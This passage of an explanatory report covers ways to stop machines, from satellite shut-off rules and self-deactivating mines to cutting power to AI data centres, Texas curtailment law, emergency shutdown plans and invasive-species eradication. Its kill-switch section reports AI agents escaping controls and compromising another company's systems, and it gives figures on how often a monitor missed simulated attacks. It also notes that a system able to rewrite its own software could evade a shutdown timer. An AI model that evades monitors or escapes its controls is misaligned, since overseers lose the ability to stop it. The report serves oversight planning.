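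Neither revival did much harm, and radio amateurs were delighted to have OSCAR 7 back. But both satellites had appeared dead for decades while they still had a working energy source. A dead battery is therefore weak evidence that a solar-powered machine has stopped for good.

### The rules for silencing satellites

Governments saw the difficulty as early as 1959, when they asked at a radio conference in Geneva for a study of how to end spacecraft transmissions "at appropriate times". The request appears in *Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1959)*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio.

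The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which are a treaty, now require space stations to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand", meaning a radio command from the ground, whenever the regulations call for it (Rule 22.1). The International Amateur Radio Union's guide for satellite builders (IARU, 2019) adds that good engineering practice requires the shut-off system to work independently of all other systems.

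Compliance has been uneven. In a 2003 circular, the ITU warned that some satellite builders might not be including the required devices, and reminded them of the rule.

Controllers could normally turn off Galaxy 15's transmitters by command, as the rule requires, but the fault that made a shutdown necessary also blocked the command. An independent receiver for the shut-off signal would make this less likely, but it would still need power, a working antenna and somebody on the ground with the right codes.

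The equivalent US rule accepts more ways of stopping a satellite's transmissions than the ITU's. FCC's *Cessation of emissions* (2020) requires satellites to be capable of "definite cessation of emissions" and lists battery life, timing devices and ground command as acceptable means. A satellite that cannot recharge its battery could meet the US rule because the battery will run out. The ITU's wording, read literally, still requires a way to silence the satellite by command before then.

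Operators can also remove a satellite's energy supply when they retire it, which engineers call passivation. They vent leftover fuel, discharge the batteries and, where the design allows, disconnect them from the solar panels. The main purpose is to prevent explosions that would scatter debris, but cutting off the panels would also prevent a revival like that of OSCAR 7. Passivation has the same weakness as the ITU rule: operators normally carry it out by command, so they could not have passivated Galaxy 15 in the summer of 2010. Some designers are wary of fitting a permanent disconnect because a fault that triggered it early would destroy a working satellite.

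### Mines that stop when the battery dies

A traditional land mine has a mechanical fuse that needs no electricity, so it can remain dangerous for decades, and there is no power supply to cut off.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states agreed in 1996, aims to limit how long mines keep working. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it bars the use of mines outside fenced, monitored and marked areas unless they self-destruct and self-deactivate. The detailed standards concern anti-personnel mines. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time. Self-deactivation means that the mine becomes inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery, that it needs to work. The United Nations (2010) used the same definition of self-deactivation in a draft protocol on cluster munitions.

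In some mines, a battery powers the electronics that detect a target and fire the detonator. Once the battery is flat, the mine can no longer do either. It still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous.

Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the battery has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. The two mechanisms together can therefore be much more reliable than either one alone.

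The US Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres, and the Army is now testing an autonomous version, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026). If a full load consisted of anti-personnel mines that only just met the protocol's limits, 96 would remain unexploded after 30 days, and about one would still work after 120 days.

Field evidence is limited, but it suggests caution about the makers' figures. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which would have left roughly a dozen unexploded. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand unexploded ones in a single sector of Kuwait. That is about 1% or more of all the mines scattered, within the protocol's 10% limit but about a hundred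 times the claimed rate. These finds are evidence about self-destruction but not much evidence about the batteries, because a mine with a flat battery also lies in the ground unexploded.

Many governments consider it insufficient to limit how long a mine stays active. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate themselves. The United States has never joined it, but pledged in 2004 that after 2010 it would use only mines that deactivate themselves. Since 2014, each new administration has changed the rules on where US forces may use the remaining anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention, citing the threat from Russia. They remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its time limits now matter more for them.

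### A signal to stop, or a supply to continue

The shut-off in the ITU rule works only if the satellite receives a signal, whereas a battery-limited mine stops when its battery runs out. This difference matters most when a part fails. A satellite with a broken receiver keeps transmitting, but a mine whose battery fails early just stops working sooner, which is a problem for the army that laid it but not for people who walk there later.

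A shutdown command lets operators choose when a machine stops. Controllers can stop a healthy satellite from transmitting within seconds, whereas an army that no longer wants a minefield may have to wait weeks for the mines' batteries to run down. Galaxy 15 eventually had both a shutdown command and a timer that would stop it if it could no longer receive commands.

A timer and a flat battery can both stop a machine without a signal, but the flat battery is harder to get around. A timer can also fail to act, as Explorer VII's did. Intelsat installed Galaxy 15's timer by radio, as software, and anyone who can change the software can remove the timer. None of the machines in these cases could do that itself, but a system that could rewrite its own software, or imitate the commands that reset the timer, might never reach the end of the 21 days. To get around a flat battery, a machine needs a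 new source of energy and not just different instructions.

Running out of battery stops a machine only if it has no other source of energy. A mine that could recharge its battery from a small solar panel would no longer deactivate this way, and OSCAR 7 came back because its solar panels had outlasted its battery. An energy self-sufficient machine therefore doesn't stop by default, so designers have to add a mechanism that stops it, such as a timer.

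An artificial limit does more harm when people rely on the machine. A mine that stops early is only one of hundreds its owner has laid, but if a fault at the ground station causes a timer to silence a healthy satellite, broadcasters across a continent lose their service. A shorter timer reduces the time a machine can run out of control but makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, and 21 days is a compromise between the two. Operators can avoid these shutdowns by having a computer send the renewal signal automatically, but then the signal no longer shows that a person has decided to keep the machine running.

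## Can the power to AI data centres still be cut, and at what cost?

Data centres on the ground still run on power that people supply and can cut off. But operators design their sites to keep working through a power cut, and many are now building their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Cutting the public supply may therefore have little effect on the computers for the first day, while everyone else on the same lines loses power immediately.

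### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre through high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the site, it passes through a bank of batteries to the servers, whose power supplies convert it to the low voltage that chips use. Diesel generators stand nearby with their own fuel tanks.

If the substation loses power, the batteries take over without interruption. They usually last only a few minutes, long enough for the generators to start, and the generators then run until the fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel for 12 hours at a site's full design load, according to *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its power grid. BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025) gives a typical range of 24–48 hours.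 The figures are compatible because 12 hours is a minimum, and a site running at half its design load gets twice as long from the same tank.

A diesel generator gets roughly 4 kWh of electricity from a litre of fuel, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 300,000 litres in 12 hours, or ten road tankers' worth. To run for longer, it would need another tanker about every 70 minutes. Anyone trying to shut the computers down would have to stop those deliveries too.

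Staff inside the building can act much faster. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries as well as the incoming supply. It works within seconds, but somebody has to be there and be willing to press it.

When people cut a data centre's power from outside, the effect depends on where they cut it. Opening the breaker on a line that serves one data centre affects only that data centre. Shutting down a shared substation also cuts off its neighbours, and a cut higher up the grid can spread further than intended. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated the loss of the 5% most central substations in Europe and measured the effect on internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other. Only 0.1% of the exchanges' sites lost power directly, but the share rose to between 9% and 52% once the grid had split into disconnected islands,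 depending on which islands could balance their own supply and demand.

A utility would also have to be careful when disconnecting several large data centres, taking them off the grid one after another rather than all at once. A grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment, so suddenly losing a lot of demand disrupts it, just as losing a power station does. In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and grid operators had to deal with the surplus. In July 2026 Texas adopted rules to keep data centres online to avoid cascading outages, according to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026).

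### What the Iberian blackout stopped

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. An overvoltage in southern Spain had tripped some power stations, the failures cascaded, and the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid. The grid lost about 15 gigawatts (GW) in five seconds, according to Beck Peccoz's *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (2025), a talk about how the blackout affected the internet exchange operator ESpanix. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again by about 17:00, but Shreedhar and colleagues put the full outage at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

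The national blackout lasted sixteen hours, longer than the minimum fuel stock would last, but the main data centres kept running, with one exception. Hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at a major data centre began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. According to Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out*, that failure disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

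Smaller data centres had more trouble, mostly because fuel could not reach them. Petrol stations had no electricity and tankers sat in traffic jams. At one small site in Madrid with a single generator, staff took fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power came back. Police escorted a water company's tanker through the traffic. A telecoms company had to ask Portugal's civil protection authorities for help with refuelling, which its representative described as "not practical at all", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*.

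Most people lost services long before any large data centre did. Trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately. Beck Peccoz estimates that mobile data lasted about two hours and phone calls about four. Traffic at four large internet exchanges fell by 33–70% within minutes and stayed at levels normal for the middle of the night. The exchanges still worked, but many of their users had no power.

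A regional blackout is therefore a poor way to stop computing, because it can disable phones before it shuts down the main data centres. A government that had deliberately cut the Iberian grid to shut down its main data centres would have achieved little after 16 hours. It would also have struggled to organise the next step. ESpanix kept a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because everyone else's phone was dead.

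Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven of them in Spain. Four came from causes such as poisonous generator fumes and fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looks for deaths that nobody had connected with the blackout by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It estimates about 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% credible interval 28 to 300), more than half of them among women aged 85 and over. It finds no clear increase in Portugal.

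Over the full week, excess deaths in Spain were no longer distinguishable from zero. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of some very frail people by only a few days. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a similar 147 extra deaths over three days, but with an interval from −35 to 330. There is therefore moderate evidence that the death toll was above the official count.

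These costs came from a blackout that lasted less than a day, in mild spring weather, while backup power kept hospitals, airports and water systems running. A blackout would have to last two days or more to exhaust the fuel at well-stocked data centres, and by then many of those backup systems would also have run out.

### Data centres with their own power plants

On-site generation, which the industry calls "behind the meter", means that a power plant at the data centre supplies it directly rather than through the public grid. xAI's campus in Memphis has used dozens of gas turbines since 2024, which was unusual at the time. Some of them have run without permits, and the legal disputes continue. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centres by October 2026, with a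 total capacity of over 115 GW, more than twice California's peak demand.

Most of these plants do not exist yet. Newsroom America quotes figures from the research firm Cleanview that put 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction, together less than a fifth of the announced total. But between June and October 2026, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). Over the same months, Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of this kind of power to one of the largest.

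Data centre developers choose on-site power mainly because it is faster. It usually costs more than a grid connection, but a connection can take up to a decade. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) note that the grid still serves most US data centres, but they forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of the new ones from 2028. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on this market. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos counts 378 GW of gas-fired capacity in development across the United States, for data centres and all other uses.

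A utility can cut power to a data centre on the grid by opening a breaker that it controls. If the data centre runs on its own turbines, the owner's staff control the supply, and the utility may have no connection to cut. If the site later connects to the grid and keeps its turbines, people would have to cut both supplies to stop it.

A gas plant still depends on gas that normally arrives by pipeline as the turbines burn it. Storing enough gas for a large site is much harder than storing enough diesel. A 100-megawatt plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 18 tonnes of liquefied gas an hour, roughly one road tanker load. A plant with no second fuel would therefore stop soon after somebody closed the pipeline valve, perhaps sooner than a grid-connected data centre with full diesel tanks would stop after losing grid power.

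Closing that valve could also do less harm than cutting the grid. Unlike electricity from a shared substation, gas in a branch line that serves a single data centre is excludable, meaning that people can deny it to one user without denying it to everyone else. A private power plant therefore takes away the grid operator's ability to shut down the data centre, but may give the gas supplier, or a government with authority over it, a more precise way to do so. Cutting off gas to a whole region would do far more harm, particularly in winter, because many homes there use it for heating.

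A data centre next to a nuclear plant can run much longer without new fuel deliveries, because a reactor runs for about 18 months between refuellings. Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to build a data centre campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, according to Construction Dive. Withholding fuel would not help in an emergency there, so the reactor's operators, who work under a government licence, would have to shut it down or disconnect the data centre.

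### How Texas can disconnect a data centre

Texas specifies in more detail than most places when a grid operator may cut off a data centre. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, covers new sites that would draw 75 megawatts or more, unless the state's utility commission sets a lower threshold. It has separate rules for customers connected directly to high-voltage lines.

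For those high-voltage customers, a utility must have a procedure for curtailing their load when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts, and must install any equipment this requires before connecting them. This applies to sites connected after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial sites and gas facilities. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), in its list of tasks under the law, calls this equipment "remote curtailment equipment", meaning a switch that the utility can operate without sending anyone to the site.

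SB 6 has a separate rule for large data centres with substantial backup power. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility tell such a site to start its generators or reduce its load. Both options help the grid equally, but starting the generators may not stop the computers, because the site can carry on computing on its own power.

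The law also covers a new data centre that shares a site with an existing power station. The Texas Secretary of State published the commission's rule for these cases in 2026. It gives the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, 120 days to study each proposal. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. A shared site must be able to cut all its consumption without payment within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, as the law firm White & Case explains in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

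The commission decided the first disputed case in July 2026. It concerned a 260-megawatt AI data centre, developed in partnership with Google, beside the 265.5-megawatt Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. An earlier data centre at the wind farm was already required to shed its full load in an emergency. The companies argued that the new one should not have to do the same, because together the two would give up about twice as much power as the wind farm could produce.

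The commission disagreed because, if the first data centre switched off and the second stayed on, the second would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the public. The developer, Crusoe, also warned that stopping within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. ERCOT should give an hour's warning "when practicable". Construction Dive reports that the order allows for physically opening a breaker if necessary.

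This is evidence that a government can create a working way to cut power to large AI sites and impose it over their owners' objections. But SB 6 is meant to protect the grid, so its emergency powers apply when electricity is short. They would not authorise ERCOT to disconnect a data centre because an AI system inside was out of control.

Disconnecting a site from the grid also doesn't switch it off. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, told Construction Dive's sister publication that the Goodnight decision in effect requires data centres of this kind to have enough backup to run fully off the grid for a meaningful period, but he called this an untested assumption. White & Case expects the 30-minute rule to encourage long-lasting storage and sites that never connect to the grid. The wider Goodnight site already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction.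 A rule that lets the state cut a site's grid supply may therefore encourage owners to install enough power of their own to keep running.

Texas has also used its power over new connections, which gives it leverage only over developers who want to connect to the grid. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances and water use could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The queue had reached 474 GW. In September the state's utility commission adopted weaker connection standards than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026).

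### Computing in orbit

A solar-powered data centre in orbit would need no electricity or fuel from the ground, but the technology is young. In November 2025 the US startup Starcloud launched a satellite about the size of a small fridge, carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, and used it to run and train small language models. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its own AI chips on groups of satellites linked by laser. Google planned to start by launching two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

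Other plans are much larger. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, and in February it took over xAI. Starcloud has described a 5-gigawatt station with solar panels about 4 kilometres on each side.

A satellite in an orbit that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, without clouds or winter to reduce it. A square metre of panel that converts 20% of the light would produce about 270 watts there, compared with an average of 42 watts at a sunny site on the ground. A machine in such an orbit could meet the energy-balance condition for years with only a small battery.

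Nobody on Earth could then withhold its power. The operator could still switch it off by radio, and a government could order the operator to do so. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it and has to supervise the companies that operate it. Other countries could bar their ground stations from exchanging data with the satellite, which would cut it off from customers there but leave its computers running. A command may not get through, as with Galaxy 15, so a timer like that satellite's would be useful on an orbital data centre if it stopped the computers as well as the radio.

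| Power supply | Who can withhold it | How long the computers then run | Who else loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with diesel backup | Utility or grid operator | About 12–48 hours, longer with fuel deliveries | Neighbours, if the cut is at a shared substation |
| On-site gas, no backup | Owner, gas supplier or pipeline operator | Until the gas left in the pipe runs low | Nobody, if the site has its own branch line |
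| Solar panels in orbit | Nobody on Earth | Until the hardware fails | Nobody |

### Why power comes last in an emergency plan

Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed proposal for when to use these switches in a loss of control. It lists five infrastructures that AI depends on, roughly in order of how much their loss would harm people, from data centres (least) to power (most). The responses fall into three classes.

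- **Class 0** covers closer monitoring, automatic kill switches and isolating particular systems. It goes no further than disrupting a single data centre.
- **Class 1** covers shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks and disabling robots.
- **Class 2** covers shutting down power and production on a wide scale.

Blacking out the public is a last resort because so much else depends on power. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and would reserve them for a threat to human control. The Iberian evidence also suggests avoiding public blackouts. Cutting power to one building, by contrast, would be a Class 0 measure.

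The plan also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system works against people. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut the system off automatically at a preset limit and are quick to reset. Stock markets use similar rules to halt trading during a crash. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. If the AI system is working against people, they would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was over.

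Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion is that people should use a class of response only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the response would cause. A simple calculation shows what this demands. Suppose an incident will cause harm L with probability p unless officials act, and a shutdown would prevent that harm at a cost C. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Officials need to be nearly certain when L is only slightly larger than C, but a probability just above 1% is enough when L is 100 times C. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before any Class 2 shutdown, which makes sense near the threshold but looks too strict for a threat to all of humanity. Caution is still reasonable, because a grid operator who acted on every 1% warning would black out the country about 100 times for each real emergency, and few governments would stay in power after a second blackout.

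Reducing C, the harm from a shutdown, helps in either case. If stocks of food and medicine halved that harm, officials could act at half the probability they would otherwise need. For this reason, Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare for the side effects of their own emergency measures, and argues that a threat to cut the power is credible only if a country can cope with the consequences.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research institute RAND, examines last-resort measures that one country could apply to the whole world at short notice. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer therefore gives priority to preventing that situation, and advises countries to plan and coordinate beforehand because hurried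 action by one country would be risky and probably not enough. The paper does not assess local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so its conclusion about existing tools does not apply to them.

Officials would also have to agree on what they were responding to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, so they wanted to identify the source quickly before choosing a response. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the source was a rogue AI, given how far it had spread in the scenario.

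The exercise recorded only what participants said when they knew nothing was at stake, but it suggests that working out who is responsible for an attack could take up much of the time available. Disconnecting a data centre is one of the few measures that makes sense under several explanations, because the computers running an attack are worth stopping regardless of who started it. This would work only if investigators could identify those computers.

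### When people depend on the machines

Being able to cut the power is of little use if nobody is willing to do it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, governments and companies need people less, and people lose influence. Each step may look sensible at the time, because a company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

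Gruetzemacher cites this argument in describing an accidental loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or cannot agree to turn it off. Butler raised the same difficulty in *Erewhon*. Cutting the power would still stop the computers, but it would also stop the work they were doing for hospitals, banks and food distributors. The people able to cut the power would be among those harmed.

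One reply is that people can depend on a service without depending on every machine that provides it. Spanish hospitals relied completely on electricity, but their generators got them through the April 2025 blackout. A hospital could likewise keep a simpler computer system, or paper records and trained staff, in case an AI service went down. Operators could also restart AI systems in a restricted mode after a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher suggests, and restore the essential services first.

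The Goodnight decision supports the related reply that governments can set the terms for shutting down a data centre before customers depend on it. Texas told the developers in advance that their data centre would have to shut down at short notice, and treated the losses as their responsibility. Customers who know that a site may have to shut down within 30 minutes have a reason to arrange an alternative.

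AI might also make it easier for people to notice that they are losing influence and to agree on what to do. That depends on the systems being trustworthy, and on people listening when the advice is to use less AI.

Backup of any kind costs money every year and earns nothing until something goes wrong, so the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would tend to reduce it. ESpanix changed its contingency plan after the blackout showed which parts did not work. The replies show that people could keep the ability to switch AI off, but only if they pay for the alternatives and practise using them. Whether they will is a political question, and Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to doubt that they will.

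### The kill switches of 2026

AI companies have begun to build kill switches, which are controls for stopping a system in an emergency, but most work through software rather than by cutting power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single plug or button could turn off a large AI system, because it runs on many computers at once.

OpenAI rebuilt its emergency procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if it finds something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company also says it wants shutdown to become fully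 automatic for severe problems.

Requiring a pause by default is a good design because uncertainty leads to a stop instead of a debate. But the pause only happens if the monitor raises the alarm. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught about half of the malicious behaviour overall. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

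MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs to use other systems. Withholding access in this way can be much more selective than cutting power, because a business can stop a misbehaving agent without shutting down a server that also runs its payroll. MuleSoft claims, as the seller, that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to get around it.

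In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should work only while they hold a valid licence. An operator whose licence had expired could not use the chips even with plenty of electricity, so the control would also work on a data centre with its own power plant or one in orbit. Like Galaxy 15's timer, it would stop the machine when a signal failed to arrive. The think tank says that versions of the technology exist but need strengthening against determined attempts to defeat them, and the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to make sure that every cutting-edge chip included it.

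Gruetzemacher proposes a similar safeguard for power stations. Every large energy source would have a physical shutdown mechanism that people controlled and no cyberattack could override, and two people would have to authorise any restart in person. President Trump has been more relaxed. Axios quotes him as saying that "we always have something to stop them", by which he meant "a little gear". The disconnection equipment in Texas is the closest any government described here has come to building such a mechanism, but a data centre with full diesel tanks could run for a day or more after the utility disconnected it.

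## What decides whether an invasive species can be eradicated?

People can't switch off a population of goats or beetles, so to eradicate it they have to remove the animals faster than they breed until none remain, and then keep others from arriving. Pest managers have done this more than a thousand times, mostly on small islands.

### Six criteria

Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six criteria for choosing between eradication and continuing control. They were writing in the mid-1990s, when by their account nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent. The criteria are:

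1. People remove animals faster than the population increases, at every density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk of removal.
4. People can detect the animals when very few remain.
5. Eradication is better value than continuing control, after discounting future benefits.
6. Social and political conditions are suitable.

A campaign will fail unless it meets the criteria on removal, immigration and breeding animals. The other criteria help decide whether eradication is worth attempting. Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, later restated the list as seven rules, keeping the same three as critical and adding that a campaign must do no net harm to the environment.

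Eradication doesn't last if the species keeps arriving from elsewhere. California's 27 "successful" eradications of insects included 15 of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. In Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, managers believed they had removed every resident fox from 204 square kilometres, but young foxes kept arriving from the surrounding countryside. Baiting around the edges cost about $16,000 a year, almost as much as the $18,000 first spent on baiting. Because this baiting could never stop, it was continuing control rather than eradication, even if no foxes remained in the middle of the reserve.

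Putting every breeding animal at risk usually takes more than one method. If some possums avoid traps and their young inherit the habit, more traps will not help. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, managers eradicated possums by combining traps, poison and trained dogs.

Discounting weakens the economic case for eradication because the costs come first and the benefits are spread over decades. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth about $6 today. Public opposition can also end a campaign that is working. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which did not work.

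### Why the last few animals are the hardest

As an inequality, the criterion on removal is

R(N) > I(N) for every N > 0

where N is the number of animals, R(N) is the number people remove in a year, and I(N) is the number the population would otherwise gain in that year.

Culling shrinks a population only if it removes animals faster than they breed. Bomford and O'Brien give annual increases of 75% for feral goats, 86% for feral pigs and 20% for feral horses. A hundred goats become 175 in a year, so hunters have to kill more than 75 of the 175, or 43%, to shrink the population. The equivalent share is 46% for pigs and 17% for horses.

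Killing slightly more than that share takes a very long time to eradicate the species. Suppose an island has 10,000 goats and hunters kill half the herd every year after the breeding season. The herd shrinks by only an eighth a year, so it takes 69 years to get down to one goat. If the hunters kill 80%, it takes about nine years.

Each kill also takes more hunting as the herd shrinks. If hunters come across goats at random, reducing a herd from two goats to one takes about as much hunting as reducing it from 10,000 to 5,000. In practice, the last goats take even more, because the survivors are often those best at avoiding hunters.

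On Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of 29 square kilometres, removing the goats took 12 years. The survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation grew back as the herd shrank, which gave the remaining goats more food, and their birth rate doubled. Hunters then had to remove twice as large a share of the herd to keep it shrinking. Finding and killing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, or almost three years of daily hunting by one person.

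Managers can make eradicating goats easier by taking advantage of how sociable they are. Hunters can put a radio collar on one, known as a Judas goat, then release it and follow it to the others. The method does not work on feral pigs, which are less sociable.

Stopping an eradication early wastes most of the effort. If hunters killed 99% of 10,000 goats and then stopped, the remaining 100 could grow back to 10,000 in about eight years. But stopping is most tempting when few goats are left, because they do little damage and each one costs so much to find.

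### Small populations that die out unaided

Once a population is small enough, it may disappear without further human effort. Ecologists speak of an Allee effect when animals or plants do worse because there are fewer of them, for example because they cannot find mates. If the effect is strong, deaths outnumber births below some threshold. People then need to satisfy the inequality only until the population falls to that threshold, and can let the rest die out.

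Some methods of insect control make it harder for a sparse population to breed. Without having to find every last insect, managers can release sterile males or spread artificial sex scent so that males cannot locate females.

Chance can also eliminate a small population. If males and females are equally common, the last four animals have a one-in-eight chance of all being the same sex. But Bomford and O'Brien warn that nobody knows the minimum viable population for most pests, and that a single fertile pair may be enough for the population to recover.

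Some species can reproduce without mating. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the marbled crayfish, whose females can carry hundreds of eggs. It also notes that individual crayfish do better when trapping thins out their competitors. A cull can therefore speed up breeding long before the population is small enough for an Allee effect to slow breeding down.

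### 173 campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases

Bomford and O'Brien drew their criteria largely from case studies. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) looked for patterns in 173 campaigns against 94 species of invertebrates, plants and plant pathogens. The campaigns began between 1914 and 2009, and 50.9% succeeded.

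The researchers recorded up to 29 facts about each campaign and analysed them with classification trees. This method divides the campaigns in two using the yes-or-no question that best separates successes from failures, then divides each group again in the same way. They gave each species the same total weight so that a few common pests would not dominate the results.

Eradication campaigns succeeded more often in man-made habitats, such as farms and gardens, than in natural or semi-natural ones. The success rate was highest in greenhouses, at 91.7%, but only 26 campaigns took place entirely indoors, so a few different outcomes would have changed that rate noticeably.

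Pluess and colleagues explain the greenhouse result by the value of the crops, which gives owners a strong financial reason to get rid of a pest quickly and stop it from reaching other growers. They could not test this assumption. A greenhouse also has walls that slow reinvasion, and staff can reach every plant. Its pests may depend on heat that people supply, but the study does not separate that dependence from the other advantages, so it cannot show that dependence on people makes a pest easier to eradicate.

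The size of the infestation mattered a great deal. Campaigns succeeded 66.7% of the time in areas below 4,905 hectares (a square 7 kilometres on each side) and 32.5% of the time in larger ones. In the smaller areas, success was close to 90% when authorities also banned the movement of plants or equipment that might carry the pest. The threshold is where the method found the sharpest difference in these data, and the researchers had no figure for area in 73 of the 173 campaigns.

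Early action also helped. Campaigns that began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection were likely to succeed, and later ones were unlikely to. Among campaigns against larger infestations, 46.6% succeeded when people acted within 11 months of noticing the problem, compared with 15.2% when they took longer. Speed probably helps partly because the pest has less time to spread, which keeps the infested area small.

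The study provides little evidence about money or effort. Fewer than half of the campaigns had even a rough cost estimate, and many of those estimates were opinions, so the researchers left cost out. They also asked how well the organisations involved had coordinated, but 120 of the 148 answers were "well functioning" and only one reported no coordination, which was too little variation to analyse. The 91.7% success rate in greenhouses could therefore reflect greater effort, easier conditions or both.

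### Islands and large areas

Pluess and colleagues were surprised to find that eradication was less likely to succeed on islands than on the mainland after they averaged out the other factors. They attributed this to differences in what mattered in each setting. Success on islands depended on whether people could reach the infested areas, while on the mainland it depended on the habitat and how the species had arrived.

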